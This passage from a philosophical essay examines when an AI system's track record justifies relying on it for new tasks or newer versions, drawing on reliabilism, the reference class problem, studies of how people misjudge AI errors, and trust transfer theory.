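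Duede argues that a deep learning model is neither kind of instrument. A trained model is a mathematical function that needs a computer to run, but whether its outputs are right depends on the function, not the electronics. When a model classifies pictures from a telescope, light from a galaxy strikes the sensor and is one cause of the output. But the physics only explains how the picture got into the computer. The label "spiral galaxy" also depends on what the model learned in training.

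The comparison with simulations looks more promising in one respect, because scientists can inspect every number and operation in a trained model. But the designers of a simulation choose its principles in advance, whereas no one chooses the principles followed by the function that training produces. Duede sees no good reason to believe that trained models contain general rules that people could understand. Without such rules, scientists cannot judge whether the model's principles are sound or when they stop applying.

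The early thermometer makes Duede's contrast less sharp. Its users had a correlation but no theory, roughly like someone with an accurate but opaque model. Duede answers that mercury always expands at the same rate when heated. But the early users could have learned this only by trying thermometers in many conditions, and scientists can also try a model on many inputs. The difference may be largely one of degree. A thermometer's limits are fairly easy to find because it responds mainly to one quantity, while an image model's limits are harder to find because pictures can differ in thousands of ways.

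### Deep learning models and experts

Experts do not have to be physically connected to what they describe, because they can give reasons. Duede separates the first-order reasons for a claim, which are the evidence and the expert's reasoning from it, from higher-order reasons to think that good first-order reasons exist. For example, a physicist may accept a theorem for higher-order reasons: the mathematician who proved it is well regarded, and the proof has passed peer review. These reasons justify the physicist's belief only because there is a proof, which other mathematicians can check. Duede follows Hardwig here, who said that the chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence.

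Likewise, the plaques are a first-order reason for the neuroradiologist's diagnosis, while her training and past accuracy are higher-order reasons. A surgeon who cannot read the scan may act on the neuroradiologist's reputation, but the norms of her field make the neuroradiologist responsible for supporting the diagnosis with evidence that another neuroradiologist could examine.

Duede leaves open whether a model can have reasons, but argues that even if it can, its opacity prevents anyone from evaluating them. High accuracy and eminent developers are good higher-order reasons, but nobody can inspect the first-order reasons they lead to. In Duede's view, explanation software does not solve this, because it estimates how the output would change if the input changed slightly, and scientists still have to infer what the model was responding to. A colleague who doubts the neuroradiologist does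 not have to infer her reasons from how she would diagnose other scans.

The plaques support the diagnosis to the same extent whether she noticed them first or last, just as a valid proof is valid even if the mathematician first believed the theorem because of a dream. Peters would reply that the reasons she gives may not be what led her to the diagnosis. That may be true, but it matters less than Peters suggests. A machine's opacity also need not matter when the machine produces something that others can check, such as a proof.

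### A protein-structure model

AlphaFold2 is a deep learning model that uses the sequence of amino acids in a protein to predict the shape the protein folds into. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether to believe its prediction for a protein whose shape no laboratory has measured. A chemist who doubts a thermometer can appeal to how mercury expands and check the thermometer in melting ice. A surgeon who doubts a neuroradiologist's diagnosis can ask for the reasons and show the scan to another neuroradiologist.

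The biologist cannot appeal to a physical process linking the protein to the prediction, because the model receives only the sequence, not the molecule. The biologist also cannot work through the derivation, as one could with a simulation based on known equations. The model's developers can explain how they trained it, but not everything it has learned about folding. The biologist can point to its accuracy on proteins whose shapes are known, and can check whether the predicted shape fits what chemists know about similar molecules. A laboratory could also determine the structure by experiment, which would make the model's opacity irrelevant for this protein but lose the time the model was supposed to save.

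*Of Opaque Oracles*, a reply to Koskinen, uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. It argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system even if there is no one they could trust to understand everything it has learned. This reply is more radical than Peters's because it rejects the second premise, which requires a trustworthy person who understands the instrument. AlphaFold2 is a good example because biologists can compare many of its predictions with measured structures. The argument may not extend to a model that sorts scans by a contestable standard of disease, since Wilholt's question of who chose the standard remains however accurately the model applies it.

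Duede concludes that deep learning requires a new kind of justification. Scientists can study a trained model by observation and experiment, much as they study nature, and use what they find to justify relying on it. They might change one amino acid in a protein's sequence and see whether the predicted shape changes as it does in real proteins. Duede admits that techniques for understanding models are not yet robust and often fail to provide the justification scientists need, but considers them promising.

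Peters recommends some of the same experiments but thinks they can produce public reasons comparable to an expert's. Duede's description seems more accurate, because the scientists who run the experiments, not the model, draw the conclusions and have to defend them. Hardwig's chain then ends with people who have evidence about how the model behaves, if not about the protein itself. That evidence is specific to the model they studied. Tests on one mercury thermometer are informative about the next because all mercury expands in the same way, but biologists who had studied AlphaFold2 would need a further reason to apply their findings to its successor.

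## When a track record supports reliance on a new task or system

We can see why tests on one mercury thermometer apply to the next, but it is less clear which other tasks or systems a record of several hundred good grammar corrections applies to. The best-known difficulty for reliabilism, the philosophical theory that gives success rates the largest role, is deciding which successes to count.

### Reliable processes and good espresso

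Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, Goldman argued from examples. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, and beliefs formed in these ways seem unjustified. Perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to the truth. Goldman left the required success rate vague, though it has to be well above 50%. Nobody has to understand the process for the belief to be justified. People could see before anyone knew how the eye worked, and computational reliabilism extends this idea to opaque computer models.

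Under the theory, justification depends only on whether the process that produced a belief is reliable, so a belief can be justified even when the believer has no evidence of that reliability. Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think so. Through this power, Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. His belief seems unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it. Someone who follows an excellent new medical assistant without evidence that it is good is in a similar position.

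A track record can supply that evidence if somebody checked the successes independently. Jonathan Vogel's example is a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full," she notes that the tank is indeed full. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is accurate, but she has only compared the gauge with itself. A patient who accepts an assistant's medical answers and remembers each one as a success has the same kind of record. The grammar user's record is better because a fluent writer can judge a correction without the assistant's help.

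Linda Zagzebski objected to reliabilism that a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable process, just as a good espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. In *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, Goldman and Olsson (2009) replied that reliability matters for what happens next. If a reliable machine made today's good espresso and is still there tomorrow, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but there is no reason to expect this if an unreliable machine got lucky. Similarly, a driver who gets correct directions at one fork in the road is more likely to get them at the next if the navigation system is reliable than if it was right by luck.

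The argument depends on four conditions, which Goldman and Olsson admit do not always hold. The same kind of problem has to come up again, the method has to be available when it does, the person has to use it again, and a method that is reliable in one situation has to be reliable in similar ones. People who use an AI assistant usually return to it with more questions of the same kind, but the provider may have replaced the model by then. A user who moves from asking about grammar to asking about travel also assumes that the fourth condition holds.

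Goldman and Olsson also stipulate that their machine is reliable, whereas a user has to infer what sort of machine it is from some good cups of coffee. A machine that reliably makes excellent espresso may still make terrible tea.

### Which success rate counts

The events that lead to a particular belief happen only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, asked how reliabilists should choose the type. In their example, Smith looks out of a window one sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The process was an instance of vision, of identifying trees by their leaves, and of forming beliefs in the daytime, and these types have different success rates. Conee and Feldman argue that until reliabilists say which type matters, reliabilism implies nothing about whether Smith's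 belief is justified.

They also want a principled rule for choosing a type, because otherwise philosophers could pick whichever one gives the verdict they already favour. Everyday categories such as "a quick glance" are too broad to provide this rule. A quick glance is enough to show that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has.

The same problem arises when an assistant tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together. That answer can be grouped with this model's outputs, with its answers to medical questions, with the outputs of language models, or with those of deep learning in general. The model might be right on 95% of all the questions people ask it, 85% of medical questions and 70% of questions about combining medicines. All three figures could be accurate, but a user who knew only the highest one might make a dangerous decision.

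Statisticians have a closely related difficulty called the reference class problem. An individual case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome differs between them. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, discusses the trial of Charles Shonubi, whom officials caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. Shonubi had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount from all eight trips. One estimate multiplied the known amount by eight. Another used data on 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport during the same period. But Shonubi also belonged to the classes of all smugglers at that airport, smugglers in general, and toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, where he worked.

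Hans Reichenbach's influential advice was to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Narrowness and reliability conflict because narrower classes contain fewer cases. Suppose the grammar user checked 400 corrections and found 392 were right, a rate of 98%. Only eight of the 400 were in legal letters, and all eight were right. Those eight are a better match for the next legal letter, but they are very few. A system that was right only 69% of the time would still get all eight right about one time in twenty.

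Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that the problem is easier for someone who makes many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that seem equally good but predict different readmission risks for many of its patients. The hospital can find out what happened to those patients, show that at least one model was wrong about them as a group, and correct it. Roth and Tolbert accept that this does not solve the problem for a single prediction. A hospital that can follow up thousands of patients can therefore discover where a model's success rate drops much more easily than one patient can.

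### Duede's argument about track records

Duede claims that past accuracy alone cannot justify relying on a deep learning model, whether that accuracy is the record of deep learning in general or of the particular model.

To calculate a general success rate for deep learning in science, someone would have to count every attempt, including the many models that researchers trained and abandoned. Nobody has access to most of those failures. Duede adds that these failures should not count for or against a particular model, since scientists judge a model by its own accuracy.

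If someone counted how often released models later failed in use, the result would be a sensible starting point for judging the next release. Models that researchers abandon before release may be poor evidence about models that pass their tests. Safety engineers already allow for evidence from past failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists the past failures of similar software among the evidence that assessors can use, though assessors still have to decide which software is similar.

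A particular model's record usually comes from a test on data that its developers set aside at random before training. Duede gives three reasons why a high score on such a test is not enough. The first is that equally accurate models can behave differently in use. The evidence comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), in which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues compared models whose training differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (a number that determines the random steps in training). The models did equally well on the data set aside for testing but gave different results on stress tests, which probe a model's behaviour on specially chosen inputs. The researchers found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

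An equation shows how this is possible. The numbers 5 and 5 satisfy *x* + *y* = 10, and so do 2 and 8. Checking only the sum can't distinguish these solutions, although the difference between the numbers is 0 in one case and 6 in the other. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if the only problem were a mismatch between the training data and the real world, identically trained models should fail in the same way. Instead, how well a model handled the mismatch could depend on an arbitrary choice.

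Duede's next reason is that unusual cases come up often in some domains. Half of a distribution's observations fall within a certain distance of its centre. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, only about one observation in 1,300 lies more than five times that distance from the centre. In a Cauchy distribution, one of Duede's examples of a distribution with "fat tails", about one in eight does. A large test set from such a domain will contain many unusual cases, but the next one may be unlike any of them.

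The third reason is that scientists usually cannot see what each model has learned, so they cannot discard the ones that rely on something irrelevant. They therefore do not know which of several equally accurate models will hold up, or under what conditions.

Duede concludes that past accuracy alone cannot justify relying on these models, not that they are unreliable. The argument is convincing when the record is a single score on randomly chosen test data, but less so when it includes stress tests and actual use. D'Amour and colleagues describe several ways to extend the record. Developers can compare a model's accuracy for different groups of people, test it on data from a different instrument, or alter one detail of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. They can do all of this without understanding how the model works.

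Medicine already tests drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, and Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* describes a similar trial of AI in breast cancer screening. The trial randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. Initial results showed similar cancer detection rates and a significantly lighter workload for staff. This is good evidence for continuing to use that system in that screening programme, but it would be weaker evidence for using it in a country with different scanners or patients. A track record can also go out of date in the same place. Ratti and Zuchowski imagine a model that learned to recognise covid-19 from its early symptoms and became less accurate as the virus mutated. Developers who did not know which symptoms the model used could not have predicted this.

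### Counting over similar cases

In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) asks which inputs a reliabilist should count when judging an AI system. Counting all possible inputs would make nearly every system unreliable. Many of the possible inputs to an image classifier, for example, are meaningless patterns of pixels.

Restricting the count to realistic pictures does not solve the problem. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Google's Inception-v3 image classifier on computer-generated images of 30 objects, mostly vehicles. It identified about 83% of the images correctly from common viewpoints. When the researchers chose positions and angles at random, its success rate for the median object was about 3%. Buijsman mentions that the classifier labelled a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned school bus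 as a snowplough. Both success rates can be correct because they cover different ranges of poses for the same model and objects.

The world can also change while the model stays the same. Before the covid-19 pandemic, some systems predicted product demand accurately enough for companies to plan their stock. Then people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks, and the predictions became highly inaccurate. Fraud detection systems had treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but during the pandemic such purchases were no longer a good sign of fraud.

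Buijsman thinks people can still get justified beliefs from AI systems in the situations where those systems work well. If so, reliabilists have to count successes over a smaller range. Buijsman limits the range in two ways:

- The inputs have to be similar to the present one, allowing only plausible changes. For a photograph of a face, the range includes similar faces but not faces with a third eye.
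- The answers have to be similar in content. If a classifier reports a hammer, the relevant cases are those where it reports a hammer and those where it should have done. A classifier may be good at recognising hammers and bad at recognising printers.

One system that classified faces by gender was right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% of the time for the group it did worst on. On Buijsman's account, a user could be justified in believing its answer about a white man's face but not about a face from that group. The system's success must also not be accidental. It might succeed, for instance, because the developers trained it on many similar cases. The range of cases must not be too small either. For example, adding two numbers instead of multiplying them gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but addition is not a reliable way to multiply twos.

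A reliabilist might say that believing a classifier about upright buses is a different process from believing it about overturned ones. Buijsman replies that the user does the same thing in both cases by believing the output, and may not even see the picture. If every factor that affected accuracy created a new process, processes would narrow until each contained only true beliefs or only false ones, and every true belief would then count as justified.

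Deciding which cases count as similar is harder for Buijsman. Alcorn and colleagues found that rotating an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could make the classifier misclassify it, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Buijsman counts such cases as similar, so a system that gets too many of them wrong is unreliable even for ordinary views. But Buijsman gives no exact boundary and accepts that choosing one is a matter of balance.

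*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) divides a language model's tasks into domains and subdomains and estimates its reliability in each. The method assumes that tasks are independent, so it excludes long pieces of work in which each step depends on earlier ones. An assistant's record of answering separate travel questions would therefore not establish how reliably it could book a whole trip.

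### A new task and a new version

Buijsman does not discuss the grammar user, but the account clearly implies that none of the 400 corrections falls within the relevant range for the assistant's first itinerary. A request for four days in Lisbon is not similar to an email with misplaced commas, nor is a hotel recommendation similar to a correction. A job application would probably be similar enough to the emails for the record to apply, while a poem in dialect would be a borderline case.

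However, Buijsman's account is about what the assistant's reliability at planning trips consists in. The grammar corrections could still be *evidence* of that reliability, just as swollen ankles can be evidence about a patient's heart. If systems that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning trips, the user's record is some evidence about the itinerary.

A new version changes the process, though the inputs and correct answers can stay the same. Buijsman's limits determine which inputs to count for a given process, but not whether an updated model is still the same process. If it is, all 400 corrections count towards its reliability; otherwise, none do. Neither answer seems right for a model that has changed only a little.

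D'Amour and colleagues found that even models that differed only in their random seed could behave differently on unusual inputs, though they did equally well on ordinary ones. This is a reason for caution, but if the maker shows that the new version matches the old one on a large sample of ordinary emails, the user has good reason to keep using it for such emails. An email in an unusual style would need a separate check.

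A success rate also depends on how far back we count. Weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so a success rate for the whole period would be too low for today's forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reliabilists have paid little attention to this problem, and Buijsman also leaves it open. If an assistant has improved over several versions, the latest version's record is the most relevant but also the shortest. This is another case of Reichenbach's conflict, in which time narrows the class.

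### Estimating one system from another's record

A calculation shows how one system's record can be evidence about another system without being part of that other system's record. Suppose experience with many AI systems suggests that their success rates average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Before anyone tests two such systems, A and B, the best estimate for each is 0.70. Let *r* be the correlation between their success rates. If *r* is 0, A's rate does not help estimate B's by this method, and if *r* is 1, the two rates are always equal. A and B could also be two versions of one assistant, or the same assistant on two tasks.

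Now suppose a long record shows that A's success rate is 0.90, which is 0.20 above the average. The estimate for B should rise by some fraction *b* of that 0.20. Averaged over many such pairs of systems, the squared error of the estimate is 0.10² × (1 − 2*br* + *b*²), which is smallest when *b* = *r*. The best linear estimate for B is therefore

0.70 + *r*(0.90 − 0.70),

and the standard deviation that remains is 0.10 × √(1 − *r*²).

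| Correlation *r* | Best estimate for B | Remaining standard deviation | Equivalent number of direct checks of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.087 | about 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.044 | about 85 |

Once A's record is long enough to establish A's rate, another ten thousand successes change neither the estimate for B nor its remaining uncertainty. The same formula applies to failures. If A's rate had been 0.50 and *r* were 0.5, the estimate for B would have fallen to 0.60.

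The last column gives the number of B's outputs a user would have to check to learn as much about B as they could from an unlimited record of A. Under the same assumptions, checking *n* randomly chosen outputs of B reduces the average squared error from 0.01 to 0.01 × 20/(*n* + 20). This equals the error that remains after an unlimited record of A when *n* = 20*r*²/(1 − *r*²). That is about seven checks at a correlation of 0.5 and about 85 at 0.9. At the higher correlation, A's record could save a lot of work, especially for medical answers that only an expert can check.

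A user cannot learn *r* from A's record, however long it is. To estimate the correlation, researchers would have to test many pairs of systems, or many systems on both tasks. Measurements of how similar AI systems are can also help. Without such data, a user has to reason from what A and B have in common, such as their training data, their design or the abilities that the two tasks require.

Shared training data, for example, might lead to shared mistakes. Alcorn and colleagues found that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled AlexNet, and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50. All three were trained on the same set of images. The figure was 75.5% for YOLOv3, which was trained on a different set. This is weak evidence that the data made the difference, because YOLOv3 also had a different task: locating objects as well as naming them. And if the other classifiers also failed on nearly all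 poses, their mistakes would overlap heavily regardless of their training data.

Whether trust should transfer therefore depends on whether the new case shares what produced the old successes. For the next version of the grammar user's assistant, this depends on how much of the old model and its training the maker kept, and for a rival's assistant, on how far the two companies' data and methods overlap. Planning a trip requires some of the same command of language as correcting an email, but it also requires facts the assistant didn't need before, such as opening hours and ferry timetables.

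## Why AI errors do not follow human patterns

To judge whether an AI system that corrects grammar well is also likely to give good travel advice, a user needs some idea of how the two abilities are related. Most people base this idea on what they know about other people. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions, but the same inference can fail for an AI system.

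### Hard questions and easy ones

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind inferring people's ability from their performance. Each person has some level of ability, and their chance of success at a task rises with that ability and falls with the task's difficulty. Success on a hard task is therefore especially good evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one of low ability.

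Suppose half the students in a class are strong and half are weak. Strong students answer 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while weak students answer 80% and 10% correctly. A student picked at random has a 35% chance of answering a hard question correctly. If she first gets an easy question right, her chance on the hard one rises only to 38%, because nearly everyone gets easy questions right. If she gets the easy question wrong, it falls to 12%. A correct answer to a hard question raises her chance on an easy one from about 90% to 96%.

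Strong and weak students find the same questions hard, but Dreyfuss and Raux found that, overall, how hard a problem was for people did not predict whether ChatGPT 3.5 would solve it. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by how many people got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it underperformed on the problems people found easy.

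On other tasks and with other models, AI errors overlap more with human ones. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles and found that puzzles with familiar answers were easier for both people and models. When the best models were wrong, their answers usually fitted one or two of the clues, as the best human player's did. But when that player could think of nothing good enough, they left the line blank, whereas the models mostly cycled through the same few answers until they reached their limit on generated text.

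### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, in subjects from law to mathematics. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers favoured pairs that might, and collected 18,972 responses. A model trained on these responses estimated the average chance that someone would revise their estimate at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

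The researchers then used this trained model to simulate people's expectations of eight language models. Expectations matched GPT-4 best for users who would give a system any question they thought it had at least a 50% chance of getting right. They matched GPT-4 worst for users who required a 99% chance, because its good answers led people to expect too much of it on other questions. The differences at 99% were small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all eight language models are now old.

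Their more general argument, which does not depend on any particular model, compares two hypothetical systems. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second can do everything the first can, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with single-variable problems too. If the user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who correctly gives the first system only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

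Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for the habit of expecting AI to struggle with the same problems people do. They asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on mathematics problems, and 222 others to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are harder for people. Their predictions fell about half as steeply as those for a person, but accurate predictions would not have fallen at all. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed a problem that people find easy than after it failed one they find hard.

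In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. On one set of problems, humans succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On a set that was harder for humans, they succeeded 23% of the time and the AI 66%. The best policy was to use humans for the first set and the AI for the second, which gives a success rate of 72% for equal numbers of problems from each set, compared with 66% for always using the AI. Yet 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for both sets when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

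Projection can also make people trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice on the website ParentData. They paired real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the user. In each pair, the users had asked the same question in different words and received equally useless answers, but one answer was a more reasonable misunderstanding. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is no help, but it is a more human mistake than recommending a brand of baby food.

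The researchers showed the reasonable mistakes to 451 current or expecting parents and the unreasonable ones to 454 others. Belief in Dewey's performance fell in both groups, but the drop was 80% larger among parents who saw the unreasonable mistakes. In that group, 39% then chose a link to Dewey over links to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. About 6 people (1.3%) went on to use Dewey, compared with about 15 (3.3%) in the other group.

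Dreyfuss and Raux think the parents overreacted, because most of Dewey's answers are highly useful. That shows the parents were too pessimistic about Dewey, but not that they reasoned badly. If chatbots that make bizarre mistakes also tend to make more mistakes overall, a bizarre mistake is a good reason to doubt a chatbot more. Testing this would require comparing many chatbots.

### Roger and the hippopotamus

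Paul Humphreys thought a bizarre mistake should count heavily against a system. In a 2020 talk that Rathkopf and Heinrichs discuss, he imagined a man called Roger who looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes. Roger is almost always right, but once he labels a cube a hippopotamus. The mistake hardly changes his success rate, yet Humphreys suggested that we would lose confidence in all his beliefs about cubes. Humphreys concluded that reliabilism is the wrong theory for neural networks.

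Neural networks do make mistakes like Roger's. In a famous example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it meets two conditions:

- **Subtlety:** it results from a change in the input that people cannot notice or would think irrelevant.
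- **Radicality:** people would find the answer wildly wrong if they knew the truth.

AI systems can make mistakes that a person with the same success rate would not. Some ordinary photographs cause these errors, even without sabotage. Rathkopf and Heinrichs attribute them to differences in how people and networks rank the possible answers. A person who misidentifies a hippopotamus might say "elephant" because the two are similar. A network can learn a different ranking, so its second-best answer may be one that no person would consider.

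Language models can also be sensitive to changes that people would ignore. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four small or older models on the same questions in seven equivalent wordings. On one set of questions, a model's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

Roger's case is less convincing than it seems. Rathkopf and Heinrichs note that if a person made this mistake, we would suspect a psychiatric disorder. That would be a good reason to doubt Roger's next answer, because something may have gone wrong with him since his earlier successes. But if a network has made one such error in every 10,000 answers since its release, another one doesn't suggest that anything has changed. Treating its error like Roger's may project a human pattern onto the network.

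### The oncologist and the medical AI

In an example from Rathkopf and Heinrichs, an oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, while a medical AI given the same data classifies her as ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the AI in 990. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the AI's higher success rate does not by itself make its verdict better justified. Doctors make familiar kinds of mistakes, so we can usually compare two doctors without considering what their mistakes are like. For the AI, we also need to know what its ten errors were like. They conclude that no error count can accurately measure how well justified a belief based on the AI is.

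The error counts are still strong evidence, and someone who knows nothing else should side with the AI when it disagrees with the oncologist. If both judged the same 1,000 patients, the oncologist made 50 errors and the AI made 10. They disagreed whenever exactly one of them was wrong, which happened at most 60 times, and the AI was right in at least five out of six of those cases.

Knowing more about the errors could reverse this verdict. Suppose 400 of the patients were textbook cases, and the AI made four of its ten errors on them while the oncologist made none. Then whenever the two disagreed about a textbook case, the oncologist was right. A reliabilist can accept this, because it is still a success rate for a narrower reference class. Rathkopf and Heinrichs are therefore right that one overall count does not settle the matter, but they have not shown that better counts couldn't. However,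 doctors can only sort patients by features they notice, and strange errors may depend on other features.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs also doubt that a yes-or-no judgement can be radically wrong, so the chemotherapy case is not a clear example of strange error. Their clearer medical example is a system that chooses between hundreds of neurological conditions and diagnoses meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour. In the chemotherapy case, the AI's errors could still be more harmful than the oncologist's. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends showing the severity of errors in test results, so that an awkward phrase does not count the same as dangerous advice. The AI's ten errors would do more total harm than the oncologist's 50 only if they were, on average, more than five times as harmful. This comparison helps people decide whether to act on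 the AI's verdict, but it does not change how likely the verdict is to be true.

Humphreys proposed accepting only models whose answers are never wrong by more than a set amount. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that no finite number of tests can show that a model meets this standard. Even 1,000 random tests without a strange error are compatible with a strange-error rate of about three in 1,000. The rule might also exclude an accurate model in favour of one that makes more mistakes of a familiar kind.

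### Durán's defence of reliabilism

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds to Humphreys's claim that a single serious error can be enough reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, however rare such errors are. One of Durán's examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software failed to convert a 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit one because the number was too large. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight.

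Durán keeps reliabilism but bases reliability on more than past accuracy. It also depends on whether developers have implemented sound scientific ideas and whether the algorithm has survived scrutiny by the relevant community. The right response to a serious error then depends on its cause:

- The error may be random. Users should run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic, but a one-off may be just bad luck.
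- Conditions may have changed, as when a face recognition system encounters people in surgical masks. Users should suspend their judgement that it is reliable until the masks come off or developers adapt it.
- The grounds for calling the algorithm reliable may have been wrong. One system supposedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy, but had no theory of crime behind it. Better-supported theories about the causes of crime defeat the claim that it is reliable.
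- Developers may have missed something. A system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Doctors could have found the mistake by checking her medical history.

Durán is right that one serious error does not necessarily discredit an algorithm for every use. The guidance software's failure on Ariane 5 was no reason to think it unsuitable for Ariane 4. But Durán's test for random errors works poorly for many AI systems. An image classifier normally gives the same output every time it processes the same picture, so it would mislabel the panda as a gibbon on every run. A chatbot's answers vary, so a mistake it makes 10% of the time will usually not appear on a second run, and users will usually dismiss it as bad luck even though it will recur.

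The advice about changed conditions is easier to follow when the change is visible, as it is with the masks. Strange errors, by definition, result from changes that people either do not notice or think are irrelevant. Durán admits that the proposed conditions probably do not cover every case. Durán also denies that 95% accuracy made the criminal classifier reliable, and so accepts much of what Rathkopf and Heinrichs say about error counts.

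Rathkopf has since developed a reliabilist account too, in *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), which argues that we should assess whole scientific workflows as well as models. Researchers who use AlphaFold, for example, already know a lot about proteins and can use this knowledge to filter out false outputs before they affect later work. Radical errors, such as labelling a cube a hippopotamus, should be the easiest to filter because nobody looking at the cube will believe them.

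Plausible errors are harder to catch. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* describes work by Zhou and colleagues on language models adapted to follow instructions. These models were right more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Participants overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. A model whose mistakes look sensible may therefore be more dangerous to a user who cannot check its answers independently.

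### Easy questions in 2026

AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a programming contest for university students and contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such systems still fail at simple tasks, using 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

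The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the top five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Small error rates can produce a drop of this size, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only about 89% of the time.

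These figures probably overstate how often the best models fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and chose those where a failure would look absurd. The results do show that people should be careful with tasks that rely on visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these tasks than with text.

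The top five models also got at least one of four tries right in every family. They could do these tasks, but not every time. We would normally expect a person who has just counted the mugs correctly to do so again.

A single test may not reveal such inconsistency. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 problems in one set on each of three runs, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 of them on all three. Their scores on the first run were too close to separate the two models clearly. Someone comparing two assistants for travel planning would learn more by asking each for the same itinerary several times, in different words. If the ferry times differ, at least one answer is wrong, but even if they agree, the user should still check the timetable, because a systematic error would appear every time.

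## How people carry trust and distrust across tasks and systems

When deciding whether to rely on a new AI assistant, most people start from their opinion of something they already know rather than testing the assistant repeatedly. Trust transfer theory, first developed in marketing and e-commerce research, describes this process. Katherine Stewart's 2003 work is still a common reference. People transfer trust when they see the familiar thing and the new one as related, for instance because both do similar work or come from the same company.

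*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* argues that the theory applies to AI systems that produce text and images. If so, someone might trust a new assistant partly because their phone has always worked, though the phone's reliability is very weak evidence about the assistant's answers. The theory doesn't specify how much trust transfers, or how closely two things must be connected for it to transfer. Researchers have measured both in experiments with robots and software.

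### From one robot task to another

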